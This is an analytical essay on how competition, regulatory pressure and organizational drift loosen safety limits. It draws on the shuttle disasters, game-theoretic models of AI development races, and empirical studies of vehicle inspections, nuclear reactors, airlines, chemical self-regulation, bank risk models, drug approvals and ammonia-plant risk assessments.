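The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, because hot gas escaped past rubber seals in one of its booster rockets. NASA had seen damage to these seals for years. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that she expected to find that managers had broken safety rules to keep to a schedule. She concluded from the records that they had followed the rules, and that the cause was "mistake, not misconduct".

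When a shuttle came back with unexpected damage to a seal, engineers analyzed it, made a repair or adjustment, and concluded that damage of that size was acceptable. After the next safe flight, their decision became a precedent. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. If a team repeatedly accepts damage up to 20 percent worse than the worst it has already accepted, each step looks small, but after ten steps it could be accepting about six times the original damage.

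She gives two reasons why nobody stopped the process. Managers and engineers both took for granted that they had to balance safety against cost and schedule. The organization also filtered what its senior people learned, so day-long arguments among engineers had shrunk to two pages and ten minutes by the final review. The engineers who opposed the last launch had written the earlier assessments that accepted the damage.

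Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, put more weight on success than Vaughan does. They argue that engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals, and that a run of successes makes them more confident, so they keep fine-tuning the system until something breaks. The two accounts could be tested by checking whether limits loosened after flights that went well, as fine-tuning implies, or after flights that came back damaged but intact, as normalization implies. It would count against Vaughan if records showed that engineers kept comparing the damage with the original design, or that managers knew the risk was unacceptable and hid it.

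The space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. NASA had treated foam strikes as a maintenance problem for years. Vaughan reports in *System Effects* that the investigators found few differences between the organizational causes of the Columbia and Challenger accidents. This appears to support her earlier account of Challenger, but it is not an independent test, because the investigators compared their findings with that account and she worked on their staff.

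Drift isn't inevitable. Vaughan (2024), in *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, compares NASA with American air traffic control, which has also been short of money for decades but has stayed safe. Controllers argue openly with one another and with managers, belong to a union, and since the 1990s have had a legal right to help design new equipment and procedures. When a new radar center near Boston combined two groups of controllers during a staff shortage, the controllers had the control room rebuilt and redivided the airspace to suit what each group could handle. The comparison supports giving front-line staff some power over safety. However, the shuttle was experimental while airplanes are standardized, and quick feedback may explain some of the difference, since controllers see the result of a decision almost at once.

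Both organizations were public monopolies. NASA had to compete for its budget, but no rival was in a position to take its customers if it delayed a launch.

### A race between two firms

Competition can give firms a reason to loosen their risk limits even when they see the danger clearly. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this for teams racing to build the first powerful AI. A simpler game with invented numbers shows the logic.

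Two equal firms compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be strict or loose about safety. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a loose firm beats a strict one 80 percent of the time. The winner has a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster if it is strict and a 10 percent chance if it is loose. A disaster costs each firm 150, whichever caused it.

| Choices | Expected payoff | Chance of disaster |
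|---|---|---|
| Both strict | 48.5 each | 1% |
| One loose, one strict | 67.7 for the loose firm, 7.7 for the strict one | 8.2% |
| Both loose | 35 each | 10% |

A firm gains 19.2 by being loose if its rival is strict, and 27.3 if its rival is loose. Both firms therefore choose to be loose, although both would be better off if both were strict. If outsiders also lost 10,000 in a disaster, they would lose an average of 900 more when both firms were loose than when both were strict, while the two firms together would be worse off by only 27.

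A firm that sets a strict limit while its rival keeps a loose one cuts the chance of disaster only from 10 to 8.2 percent, and gives up most of its chance at the prize. Anthropic made a similar argument when it dropped its promise to pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) extends the argument to catastrophes that would hurt every player equally. If a firm that holds back expects its rival to go ahead with the same danger, it faces the same loss either way, so the size of the loss doesn't affect its decision.

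In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose how many precautions to take rather than just being strict or loose. Suppose dropping all precautions would help a team as much as going from the lowest possible skill to the highest, and each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If two teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, it is 80 percent. If there are two teams and each considers a rival's success only half as bad as a disaster, both take every precaution.

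In this model, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 percent if each of the two hostile teams learns its own skill, whether or not it also learns the other's. Teams take risks to catch up when they know they are weak, or to stay ahead when they see a rival close behind.

### What would make strictness pay

In the two-firm game, the firms choose loose limits mainly because a loose firm moves faster than a strict one. They also do so because they bear only a small part of the harm and race only once. The table shows how much a single feature would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the firms to choose differently.

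| Change to the game | For a firm to stay strict if its rival is strict | For a firm to be strict whatever its rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for being loose | Above 19.2 | Above 27.3 |
| The same penalty, if inspectors catch half of loose firms | Above 38.4 | Above 54.6 |
| Damages paid by the firm that causes a disaster | Above 256 | Above 569 |
| Each firm's own loss in a disaster, now 150 | Above 417 | Above 1,667 |
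| Loose firm's chance of beating a strict one, now 80% | Below 57.8% | Below 55.9% |

A penalty of 25 would keep two strict firms strict, but it wouldn't make two loose firms strict again, because each would still do better by staying loose while the other did. Preventing a race therefore takes a smaller penalty than ending one. Real penalties can also be far too small. If the prize of 100 were $10 billion, even the lower penalty of 19 would be $1.9 billion, whereas California can seek at most $1 million for one violation of its AI law.

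Damages have to be much larger than a penalty because a firm pays them only if it causes a disaster. In the game they exceed the whole prize, and a firm that cannot pay them will not be fully deterred by them. *Strategic Preemption* holds that liability still deters firms even though enforcement would fail after an existential catastrophe. That is hard to accept unless the firm pays something in advance, because a firm that expects nobody to be left to sue it has no damages to fear. Insurance can solve part of the problem, because an insurer that charged loose firms 30 more than strict ones would have the same effect as a penalty, as long as it could tell them apart.

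*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that competition does not always reduce safety, partly because reliable systems have other benefits. If customers preferred the strict firm's product enough to cut the loose firm's chance of winning from 80 to 55 percent, both firms would choose to be strict without any penalty. A hospital might well pay more for an AI model that makes fewer mistakes. But customers mainly reward safety that protects them. A water company that buys chlorine has little reason to pay extra to protect people who live beside the chlorine plant, and most chatbot users would gain little from paying to keep the chatbot from helping terrorists.

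### Promises to match a rival

Each firm could promise to stay strict as long as the other does, and to loosen if the other loosens. If the promises bind and each firm can see the other's conduct in time, a firm that loosens gets 35 instead of 67.7, so it does better by staying strict and getting 48.5. If the rival notices only some of the time, the promises still keep both firms strict when the chance of noticing is above 59 percent.

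When a firm promises to keep its limit strict only if its rival does the same, its threat to loosen is believable without a contract, because a firm whose rival has a loose limit does better with a loose limit too. The commitment to stay strict needs enforcing, since a firm that expects its rival to stay strict can gain 19.2 by loosening its own limit. AI companies' competitor clauses have this weakness, because a company can rewrite its own policy at any time. A mistaken belief that a rival has loosened its limit can also lead both firms to loosen theirs.

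Firms that expect to compete again may not need a binding promise to keep their limits strict. If the two firms race repeatedly and one loosens its limit, it gains 19.2 once but loses 13.5 in every later race, because its rival then loosens too. Staying strict is the better choice if, after each race, the chance of another is above 59 percent. This offers little reassurance where people expect one winner to take nearly everything.

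In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can end both firms' profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the risk is high, full-speed racing is no longer stable. The two-firm game shows a similar pattern as a firm's own loss in a disaster rises past 417 and then 1,667. Firms can therefore hold back out of self-interest, but only if they have enough to lose themselves.

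Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide new capabilities, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, but in their model each team chooses its precautions only once, so it can't use what it learns to answer a rival's cheating. Openness is more likely to help when firms can watch each other and respond.

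People respond this way, at least in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants took their opponent's previous behavior into account, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The game was simplified, so the result is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size in a real company.

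If a rule binds every company, none has to trust the others to slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three AI companies during the period in which AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4 percent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down, but not to the same pace. In this model, the White House accord would not slow the race because it adds audits but lets each company choose its speed.

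Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from an outside group's scenario, then set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose that pace. The model therefore estimates how much a common rule might achieve if AI companies are racing this fast, but it isn't evidence that they are. It also leaves out any reward from customers for going slowly.

### Pressure on the people who set the rule

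A common rule takes the choice away from the firms, but they can still press the regulator to loosen it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose that each year a looser rule would save five companies $10 million each and cost 50 million people $2 each. The public would lose twice as much as the companies gained, but each company would have enough at stake to hire lobbyists, while few people would bother to write to the regulator over $2.

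Capture doesn't always make rules looser. Established companies may want strict rules that newcomers can't afford to meet, and Fudenberg and Koh note that critics of slowing AI development have warned of this. Capture also can't explain every change in the rules. The chemical industry's interest in a weaker EPA accident rule has been fairly constant, yet the agency has switched between tightening and loosening the rule as presidents changed.

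Governments can also compete with each other. A shipowner can choose the country in which to register a ship, so a country with strict inspections may lose business to a lax one. Rasmussen describes insurers, who might have insisted on safer ships, and national authorities as "neutralised by competition" in the weak shipping market of the 1980s. In the two-firm game, a penalty of 30 would normally make both firms strict. If a firm could avoid it by moving abroad at a cost of 10, the effective penalty would be only 10, and both firms would choose loose limits again.

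The strength of this pressure depends on where the harm falls and where the customers are. A town that uses lax rules to attract a chemical plant has to live beside it, while a country can register unsafe ships that may never enter its ports. A large market can raise standards, because companies have to meet its rules to sell there, wherever they are based. The European Union's power to withdraw an AI model works this way, as long as companies would rather comply than leave.

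A public body that runs a hazardous operation has no commercial rival, but it still has reasons to accept more risk, because someone has to pay for the delay when an inspector stops work. NASA needed to meet its launch schedule to keep its funding, and it cut its safety staff even as it flew more often. After Challenger, a presidential commission told NASA to create an independent safety office with authority over all its safety staff. According to Vaughan, the new office never got that authority, and the safety offices at NASA's centers still got their money from the programs they were supposed to check.

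### When a looser limit is justified

Engineers often set the first limits when they know least, and add wide margins to cover what they don't know. If research showed that the loose firms in the game caused disasters only 1 percent of the time, strict limits would merely slow them down. The firms that hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model also keep advancing. Once they are level with safety research, they raise the capability they allow themselves as fast as the research advances, and the risk stays at zero.

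But NASA's engineers also thought they were learning. Their increasingly sophisticated tests seemed to confirm that a second seal would hold if the first failed, and the shuttle kept coming back. Yet 24 launches without a disaster were weak evidence of safety. Even if each launch had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would have been a 38 percent chance of getting through all 24.

The FDA had much better grounds for dropping its caps on the heart risk of diabetes drugs, because the large trials behind that decision would probably have revealed a danger if there had been one.

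## Statistical studies of competition, self-regulation and deadlines

In the two-firm game, firms loosen their limits when this wins them customers and most of the harm falls on others. Researchers have tested versions of this prediction on garages, reactors, airlines, chemical plants and banks, with mixed results.

### Garages that compete to pass cars

New York State limits how much a car may pollute, but private garages test the cars. The state also fixes the price of a test, so a garage can attract drivers by passing their cars but not by charging less.

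*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million car tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. It compared garages with different numbers of rivals within 0.2 miles, controlling for the neighborhood and for each car's model, age and mileage. Each extra rival was associated with an increase of 0.089 percentage points in the share of cars that passed. Only 7 percent of cars failed, so this increase represents about one in 80 of the cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had roughly three times the average effect. The researchers estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests if no garage had had a rival within 0.2 miles.

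Garages have a good financial reason to be lenient. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return the following year, and repairs bring in far more than tests, which cost only $11 outside the New York City area. On the study's figures, servicing a 2006 Jeep earned a garage about $1,100 a year before overheads, and 42 percent of owners returned. If everyone who returned for a test also had the car serviced there, failing a Jeep would reduce the garage's expected earnings the next year by about $50.

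Bennett and colleagues accept that they can't prove cause and effect, because garages choose where to open and places with many garages may differ in other ways. But several details fit their explanation better than the alternatives. Garages that test only their own organization's vehicles have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby. The effect appeared in cars from 1996–2000 but not in newer ones, whose faults were harder for a mechanic to hide under the testing rules. New garages, which had to win customers from established ones, responded about four times as strongly to each rival.

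Sweden tried to prevent this problem when it opened car inspections to private companies in 2010, by barring inspection stations from doing repairs and letting them set their own prices. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections from the following five years, in which the number of stations more than doubled. They followed each station as rivals opened nearby. In an earlier version, in Habte's *Essays on competition and consumer choice* (2018), one more competitor raised the pass rate by 0.43 to 0.86 percentage points.

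About 29 percent of Swedish cars failed, so each additional competitor led stations to pass 1.5 to 3 percent of the cars that would otherwise have failed, compared with 1.3 percent in New York. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the Swedish study counted rivals as far away as 28 kilometers or more. But Sweden's precautions did not remove the effect. Swedish stations earn a second fee when they fail a car and inspect it again, so the wish to keep customers must have outweighed this incentive to fail cars.

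The main weakness of the Swedish result is that stations may open where people are buying newer cars, which pass inspection more often. Habte and Holm tried to correct for this by using only the growth in competition that a town's population predicts. This correction works less well if growing towns also have newer cars.

Stricter limits do not solve the problem if the people who apply them manipulate the results. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder found that when a state tightened its emissions standard, more than half of the cars that should have been newly at risk of failing passed immediately. The pollution the state accepted therefore fell by much less than the change in the written limit implied.

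Something similar can happen in finance, where companies pay agencies to rate the risk of their bonds. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose when a third agency entered the market. Legally, ratings are opinions rather than pass-or-fail tests, so an agency can become more generous without breaking any rule.

### Reactors sold into competitive markets

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sell electricity at market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that changed hands with those that did not, before and after the sales. This comparison removes the effect of any trend common to all reactors, such as better technology.

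The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also produced more electricity, so the improvement did not come from running them less. In a summary of the research, Hausman (2014) cautions that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare.

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated the analysis for emergency shutdowns after correcting what they considered errors in the data and methods. The improvement became much smaller, and was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded in *Comment*. The replication weakens the claim that competition made reactors safer, but does not suggest that competition made them more dangerous.

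Hausman's explanation is that shutdowns are expensive for the owner. A reactor is cheap to run once it is built, so most of the price of its electricity is profit. If a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $30 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run, each day out of service costs its owner $720,000. A utility with regulated prices may be able to recover much of that loss from its customers, so it has less reason to prevent the faults that lead to shutdowns.

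Better management, rather than competition, may explain part of the gain. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson, 2019) cites a study of Indian states that moved their coal plants into separate companies the states still owned, after which unplanned outages fell by 25 percent. Private American owners may likewise have run their reactors better because they specialized in running them.

Hausman acknowledges that none of this measures the risk of a catastrophe. Core damage is so rare that the plant sales could have tripled its probability without causing any in ten years. Small faults may indicate the larger risk, but only if the same maintenance prevents both. An owner who cares about lost revenue will fix a pump that keeps stopping the reactor, but might still neglect a backup generator that is needed only in a disaster.

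Hausman also thinks the result depends on a regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. Without one, an owner could keep running a reactor with known faults and lose nothing until it failed. The incentive to keep a plant safe may also disappear when it is about to close for good, because its owner has few future profits to protect.

### Airlines short of money

Competition can also affect safety by reducing profits. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's accidents with its profits in the previous year. Using the previous year's profits avoids counting losses caused by the accidents themselves.

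Rose found that an airline whose operating margin was 7.6 percentage points higher had 7.4 percent fewer accidents. For a typical airline in the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The uncertainty ranges from about 15 percent fewer accidents to very slightly more. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline only with itself in better and worse years, so it is unlikely to exist simply because good managers produce both profits and safety.

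The effect seemed strongest among the smaller airlines and was unclear among the largest. Rose then looked at incidents, which are dangerous events that stop short of an accident and are much more common. Each extra percentage point of profit margin was associated with 4 to 8 percent fewer reported incidents at the smaller airlines, but higher profits were associated with more reported incidents at the largest. Airlines partly decide what to report, so the increase may reflect more honest reporting rather than more danger. Rose suggests that the largest airlines may differ because regulators watch them more closely or because they can borrow more easily in a bad year.

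The United States stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, and Rose found no increase in accident risk afterwards. But new technology was making flying safer over the whole period, so competition could still have slowed the improvement.

In a later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, Madsen found that accidents were most likely when profits were close to the airline's target, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. The likelihood of an accident fell by 7 percent for every 10 percent that profits were above or below the target.

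This makes sense if managers cut safety spending when a small cut would let them meet a profit target. An airline that expects to earn $97 million and has promised $100 million can close the gap by postponing $3 million of maintenance. One that expects $50 million can't, so it has less reason to try. Madsen's finding conflicts with Rose's for airlines in deep financial trouble, which are relatively safe in Madsen's study and relatively dangerous in Rose's. The two studies cover different periods and airlines, and Rose measured profits themselves rather than their distance from a target. Both suggest that an airline's finances affect its safety, even though an accident would be terrible for business.

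### Workers and carmakers

The results of other studies also conflict. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes research that found firms facing more competition spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. The researchers conclude that competition deters misconduct. But injuries cost employers money through lost work, compensation and higher wages, so firms under competitive pressure have a financial reason to prevent them. The main difficulty in comparing injury rates is that firms in competitive industries may do different work.

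Carmakers have less to lose from pollution. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that used emissions measured on the road, because Volkswagen had programmed its cars to behave differently in a laboratory. The researchers measured competition by each company's market share and the number of similar models available. Cheating was more common where competition was fiercer. Cars with many rivals may also have emissions that are harder to control, and a statistical model can only partly separate the two factors. Still, the result matches the one for garages, where most of the people who breathe the exhaust are not customers.

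### Responsible Care: more pollution, fewer accidents

An industry can agree on common standards to try to stop its members from competing on safety. The best-studied attempt is Responsible Care, which the American chemical industry's trade association adopted after gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. Nash notes in a chapter for the National Academies that trade associations have written codes of practice for their members only in industries the public distrusts.

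When one chemical plant poisons a town, people blame the whole industry. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that this gives firms a shared reason to improve but also lets each leave the work to the others. A company can join a self-regulation program and benefit from the better reputation without changing anything, and the worst polluters have the most to gain from doing so.

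King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, used government records of toxic emissions to compare members of the Responsible Care program with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than nonmembers, and King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. Emissions were falling across the industry at the time, so a company could point to real progress that the program had not caused. Lenox attributed most of that progress to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

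Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) studied pollution from more than 3,000 chemical plants between 1988 and 2001, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. They found that membership in Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. But in a companion study, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that membership cut accidents by about 3 per 100 plants a year, or 69 percent.

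Both findings can be true, because preventing an accident saves the company money while capturing routine emissions often costs it money. Suppose a serious accident costs a company $20 million in wrecked equipment and lost production. Preventing 3 accidents a year per 100 plants then saves an average of $600,000 a year per plant. If equipment to capture fumes costs $500,000 a year and recovers only $50,000 worth of chemicals, the company loses $450,000 a year by installing it. A company also benefits from helping its rivals prevent explosions, because an explosion at their plants would bring it bad publicity too. It has less reason to help them reduce legal emissions, which rarely make the news.

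Membership might even have contributed to the extra pollution, if it reassured regulators and neighbors enough that they put less pressure on members. This effect is harder to show than the extra pollution itself.

The biggest weakness of all three studies is that companies chose whether to join. If dirtier companies joined because they expected trouble, their pollution might have been higher anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to correct for this by predicting membership from outside influences, which works only if those influences affect pollution and accidents solely through membership. A reduction of 69 percent is surprisingly large for a voluntary program, so the direction of the result is more believable than its size.

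The trade association has since replaced the original codes with a management system, which members have had to have certified by outside auditors since around 2005. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, published by the Tuck School of Business, King argues that successful programs often use outsiders to check compliance, and says a government report credited King and Lenox's research with helping to improve Responsible Care. But the pollution studies use data from before 2005, so they can't show whether certification changed what plants emitted. A good test would compare members' emissions with nonmembers' before and after that year.

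There is reason to expect only a modest effect, because the auditors certify a company's management system, not its level of pollution or risk.

### Banks that estimate their own risk

Banks provide a clearer test of what happens when a regulator fixes the limit and the firm estimates the risk. The Basel accords, a set of international rules, require a bank to fund part of its lending with shareholders' money, called capital. Capital absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers have to. The minimum is 8 percent of the bank's loans after weighting them by risk. A €100 million loan therefore requires €8 million of capital if its weight is 100 percent and €4 million if its weight is 50 percent.

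Since 2007, large European banks have been able to use their own models, if their supervisor approves, to calculate the risk weights that determine how much capital they need for their loans. A bank that estimates a lower chance of default needs less capital for the same loan. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied German banks that moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for a time the same bank had some loans under its own models and others under standard weights.

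Banks systematically underestimated the risk of loans for which their estimates determined how much capital they had to hold. In an earlier version of the paper, actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage point, so if a bank estimated that 1 percent of borrowers would default in a year, 1.5 to 2 percent might have done so. Yet the banks charged these borrowers higher interest rates, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk and left it out of their reports to the regulator.

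The financial crisis began soon after the new rules and could have made any honest forecast look too low. But it also affected loans under the standard weights, which did not show the same pattern. A more serious problem is that the banks had some say over which loans to move first. They might have started with those whose risk was hardest to estimate, although that would not explain the higher interest rates.

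Plosser and Santos (2018) avoided part of this problem by studying American loans that several banks had made jointly. The borrower's chance of default should have been the same for every bank in the loan. Banks with less capital, which had the most to gain from a low estimate, tended to report lower risk.

The bank regulators responded in 2017 by agreeing on an output floor. A bank may still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted loans can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give.

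| Loans worth €100 billion under the standard weights | Risk-weighted total | Capital required at 8 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | €100 billion | €8 billion |
| Bank's own models, no floor | €55 billion | €4.4 billion |
| Bank's own models, with the floor | €72.5 billion | €5.8 billion |

The floor limits how much a bank can gain from a favorable estimate, and nobody has to prove that the estimate is wrong. In this example, it removes €1.4 billion of the €3.6 billion the bank had saved. The European Union is phasing it in, from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030.

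A drawback of the floor is that once a bank reaches it, a safer set of loans no longer reduces the capital the bank needs. If two loans have the same standard weight, the bank may prefer the riskier one, which pays more interest. The standard weights also have to be roughly right, since the floor is a percentage of them. Chemical plants and AI developers have no standard estimate of this kind, though the Dutch government's prescribed method for calculating chemical risks could serve as one.

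### Approvals just before a deadline

Regulators can loosen a standard when they run out of time. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied drugs the FDA had approved since 1950 to see whether the deadlines that came with user fees affected safety. After the deadlines began in 1992, the agency made a much larger share of its approvals in the last weeks before a deadline.

In one study, the odds that a company would later withdraw a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for those approved at other times. If 2 percent of other drugs were withdrawn, about 10 percent of those approved just before a deadline would be. Withdrawals are rare, so the plausible range was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8 times, and a few errors in the data could change the result a great deal.

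FDA staff challenged the data in the same journal, arguing that mistakes had produced the link. The researchers corrected their records, reran the analysis, and reported that drugs approved just before a deadline still had more safety problems. Both sides had a stake in the result, so the dispute makes the original figure of 5.5 hard to rely on. Carpenter and colleagues found the same pattern in a fuller 2012 study that also covered safety alerts and severe warnings.

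Even with perfect data, the comparison could mislead, because reviewers may approve easy drugs early and argue about difficult ones until just before the deadline. The difficult drugs would cause more problems even if reviewers had unlimited time.

Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) avoided part of this problem by studying dates unrelated to a drug's formal deadline. In several countries, regulators approved unusually many drugs in December, at the end of a month and before major holidays. Patients later suffered more hospital stays, deaths and other serious side effects from these drugs. There is no obvious reason for reviews of difficult drugs to end just before a holiday, so haste is a more likely explanation. Companies may still time their applications, which would make drugs approved at different times of year less comparable.

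*Uranium Triangle* (2022) reports that American nuclear reactors had fewer reportable safety events if their operating licenses had taken longer to review. The true benefit of a longer review could be larger than it appears if regulators spent more time on poorly built reactors, as they presumably would. But a delay also gives the owner more time to finish the plant and train its staff, so the regulator's scrutiny may not explain the whole difference. The finding still deserves attention now that the NRC is under orders to license reactors faster.

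### Which limits competition loosens

The studies of competition itself differ mainly in whom loosening helps and whom it hurts.

| Business | What customers gain if the firm is less strict | Who bears most of the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car testing in New York and Sweden | Their car passes | Everyone who breathes the air or uses the road | More competition, more passes |
| Carmaking | Possibly a cheaper or more powerful car | Everyone who breathes the air | More competition, more cheating |
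| Nuclear power | Nothing they would notice | The owner, for small faults; the neighbors, for a disaster | No measured worsening after sales into competitive markets |
| Airlines | Possibly a cheaper ticket | Passengers, crew and the airline | No rise in accidents after deregulation, but more accidents at less profitable airlines |

Competition did the clearest damage where customers wanted the limit loosened and the firm lost nothing by agreeing. It did not visibly reduce safety at reactors, where a fault quickly cost the owner money and a regulator could shut the plant down. Airlines fall in between. Passengers want safe flights but can't see whether an airline has postponed maintenance, so an airline short of money can save on it for a while.

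Responsible Care fits the same pattern, although it was an agreement between firms rather than a case of competition. Accidents that hurt its members fell, but pollution that mostly hurt others did not. The German banks also kept the gain from a low estimate of risk, while a bank's failure could hurt depositors and taxpayers.

The contrast between garages and reactors may partly reflect sample size. Researchers could detect a change of less than a tenth of a percentage point in 28 million car tests, but could miss a much larger change in data from about a hundred reactors. A study that finds no loosening at reactors is therefore weaker evidence than a study that finds loosening at garages.

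AI companies resemble both groups, depending on the safeguard. A company that cuts corners on reliability may lose business as quickly as the owner of a broken reactor, but some customers would welcome a model that refused fewer requests. Competition is therefore more likely to weaken safeguards against misuse than those that keep the product reliable. A developer could have an excellent record with its customers while exposing everyone else to more risk.

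## Controlled tests: who makes the estimate and who pays for it

The German banks underestimated risk when a low estimate saved them money. Engineers can also get an estimate badly wrong when they have nothing to gain from the error. A limit of 1 in 10,000 a year does little good if the estimate they compare with it is a hundred times too low. Researchers have tested how much estimates of the same plant differ, and whether inspectors report more truthfully when the plant no longer chooses and pays them.

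### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

In the ASSURANCE project, seven European teams separately assessed the risks of the same ammonia storage site between 1998 and 2001. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports the results. The site had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. The teams came from regulators, research institutes, universities and consultancies, and all received the same documents. The European Commission funded the project, so no team had a client hoping for a low figure.

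Six of the teams estimated how often each accident on a common list would happen. The table shows the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest, first when each team used its own assumptions and then after the organizers had set some of them.

| Accident | Highest ÷ lowest, own assumptions | Highest ÷ lowest, shared assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurized tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
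| Ship's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 615 |
| Truck's unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Refrigerated tank bursts | 100 | 50 |
| Truck's tank bursts | 150 | 3,100 |

Much of the initial spread in the estimates came from different assumptions about the plant. One team assumed that the 10-inch pipe was in use for 20 hours a year, and another assumed 8,000. The teams counted anywhere from 10 to 1,000 meters of the pipe that feeds the site. After they agreed on lengths, hours and deliveries, most of their estimates still differed by a factor of 10 to 100. They used different databases of past failures, or took different numbers from the same one, and disagreed about which causes to include.

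A more thorough analysis does not necessarily bring agreement, as the estimates for the truck's unloading arm show. One team split the accident into four causes but found data for only one, so it guessed how likely the other three were. Those guesses accounted for most of its estimate of about 1 in 480 a year, which was 350 times the next highest. The other teams' lower estimates look more reasonable, but they are too low if those teams overlooked real causes.

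The teams also disagreed about how far the gas would spread. Their estimates of how much ammonia would evaporate if a ship's tank burst on the river ranged from 8 to 60 percent. Some took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all its contents would escape at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid.

These differences affect where planners would allow homes. Five teams produced risk contours that could be compared, and the organizers converted each contour into a circle of the same area. For a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, the radius ranged from 125 to 1,310 meters, a 110-fold difference in area. For a risk of 1 in a million, the Dutch limit for homes, it ranged from 820 to 1,676 meters. A house 1,200 meters away would meet the Dutch limit according to three of the teams but not the other two.

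One team gave the highest frequency for nine of the eleven accidents in the first round and also drew the largest circles. Some analysts are evidently more cautious than others, so a company that can choose its analyst can lower its estimated risk without anyone being dishonest. Hiring the team with the smallest 1 in 100,000 circle instead of one with an average result would shrink the estimated danger zone by a factor of about 24.

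All six teams that calculated frequencies put a truck's tank bursting among the least likely accidents, and they largely agreed on the most likely ones. Engineers can therefore have more confidence in an analysis that ranks a site's hazards than in one that puts the site just below a limit. Because the organizers had invented a dense population around the site, the teams also agreed that it exceeded the Dutch guide value for accidents with many deaths. At a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year, the guide value allowed accidents with 10 deaths, and the teams' estimates ranged from 20 to 2,000 deaths.

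The seventh team counted how many separate things had to go wrong before each accident, instead of estimating frequencies. This method ignores how good each safeguard is. The team rated a burst truck tank among the most likely accidents and the failure of the ship's unloading arm among the least likely, nearly the reverse of the other teams' ranking.

Lauridsen and colleagues could measure only how well the teams agreed, since nobody knows how often that 10-inch pipe breaks. The exercise covered one plant, and the teams had less contact with its staff than they would in a normal study, which probably widened the spread of the first set of results. But a regulator may not be able to detect such differences from the stated margins of error. In an earlier European exercise on the reliability of technical systems, the teams' error ranges were much narrower than the gaps between their estimates.

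Around 1990 another European benchmark also used an ammonia site with a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, one participant, the consultancy Technica, planned to analyze the site twice, once with its software's default settings and once with more data prepared by hand. Comparing the two analyses can separate the effect of effort from differences between teams.

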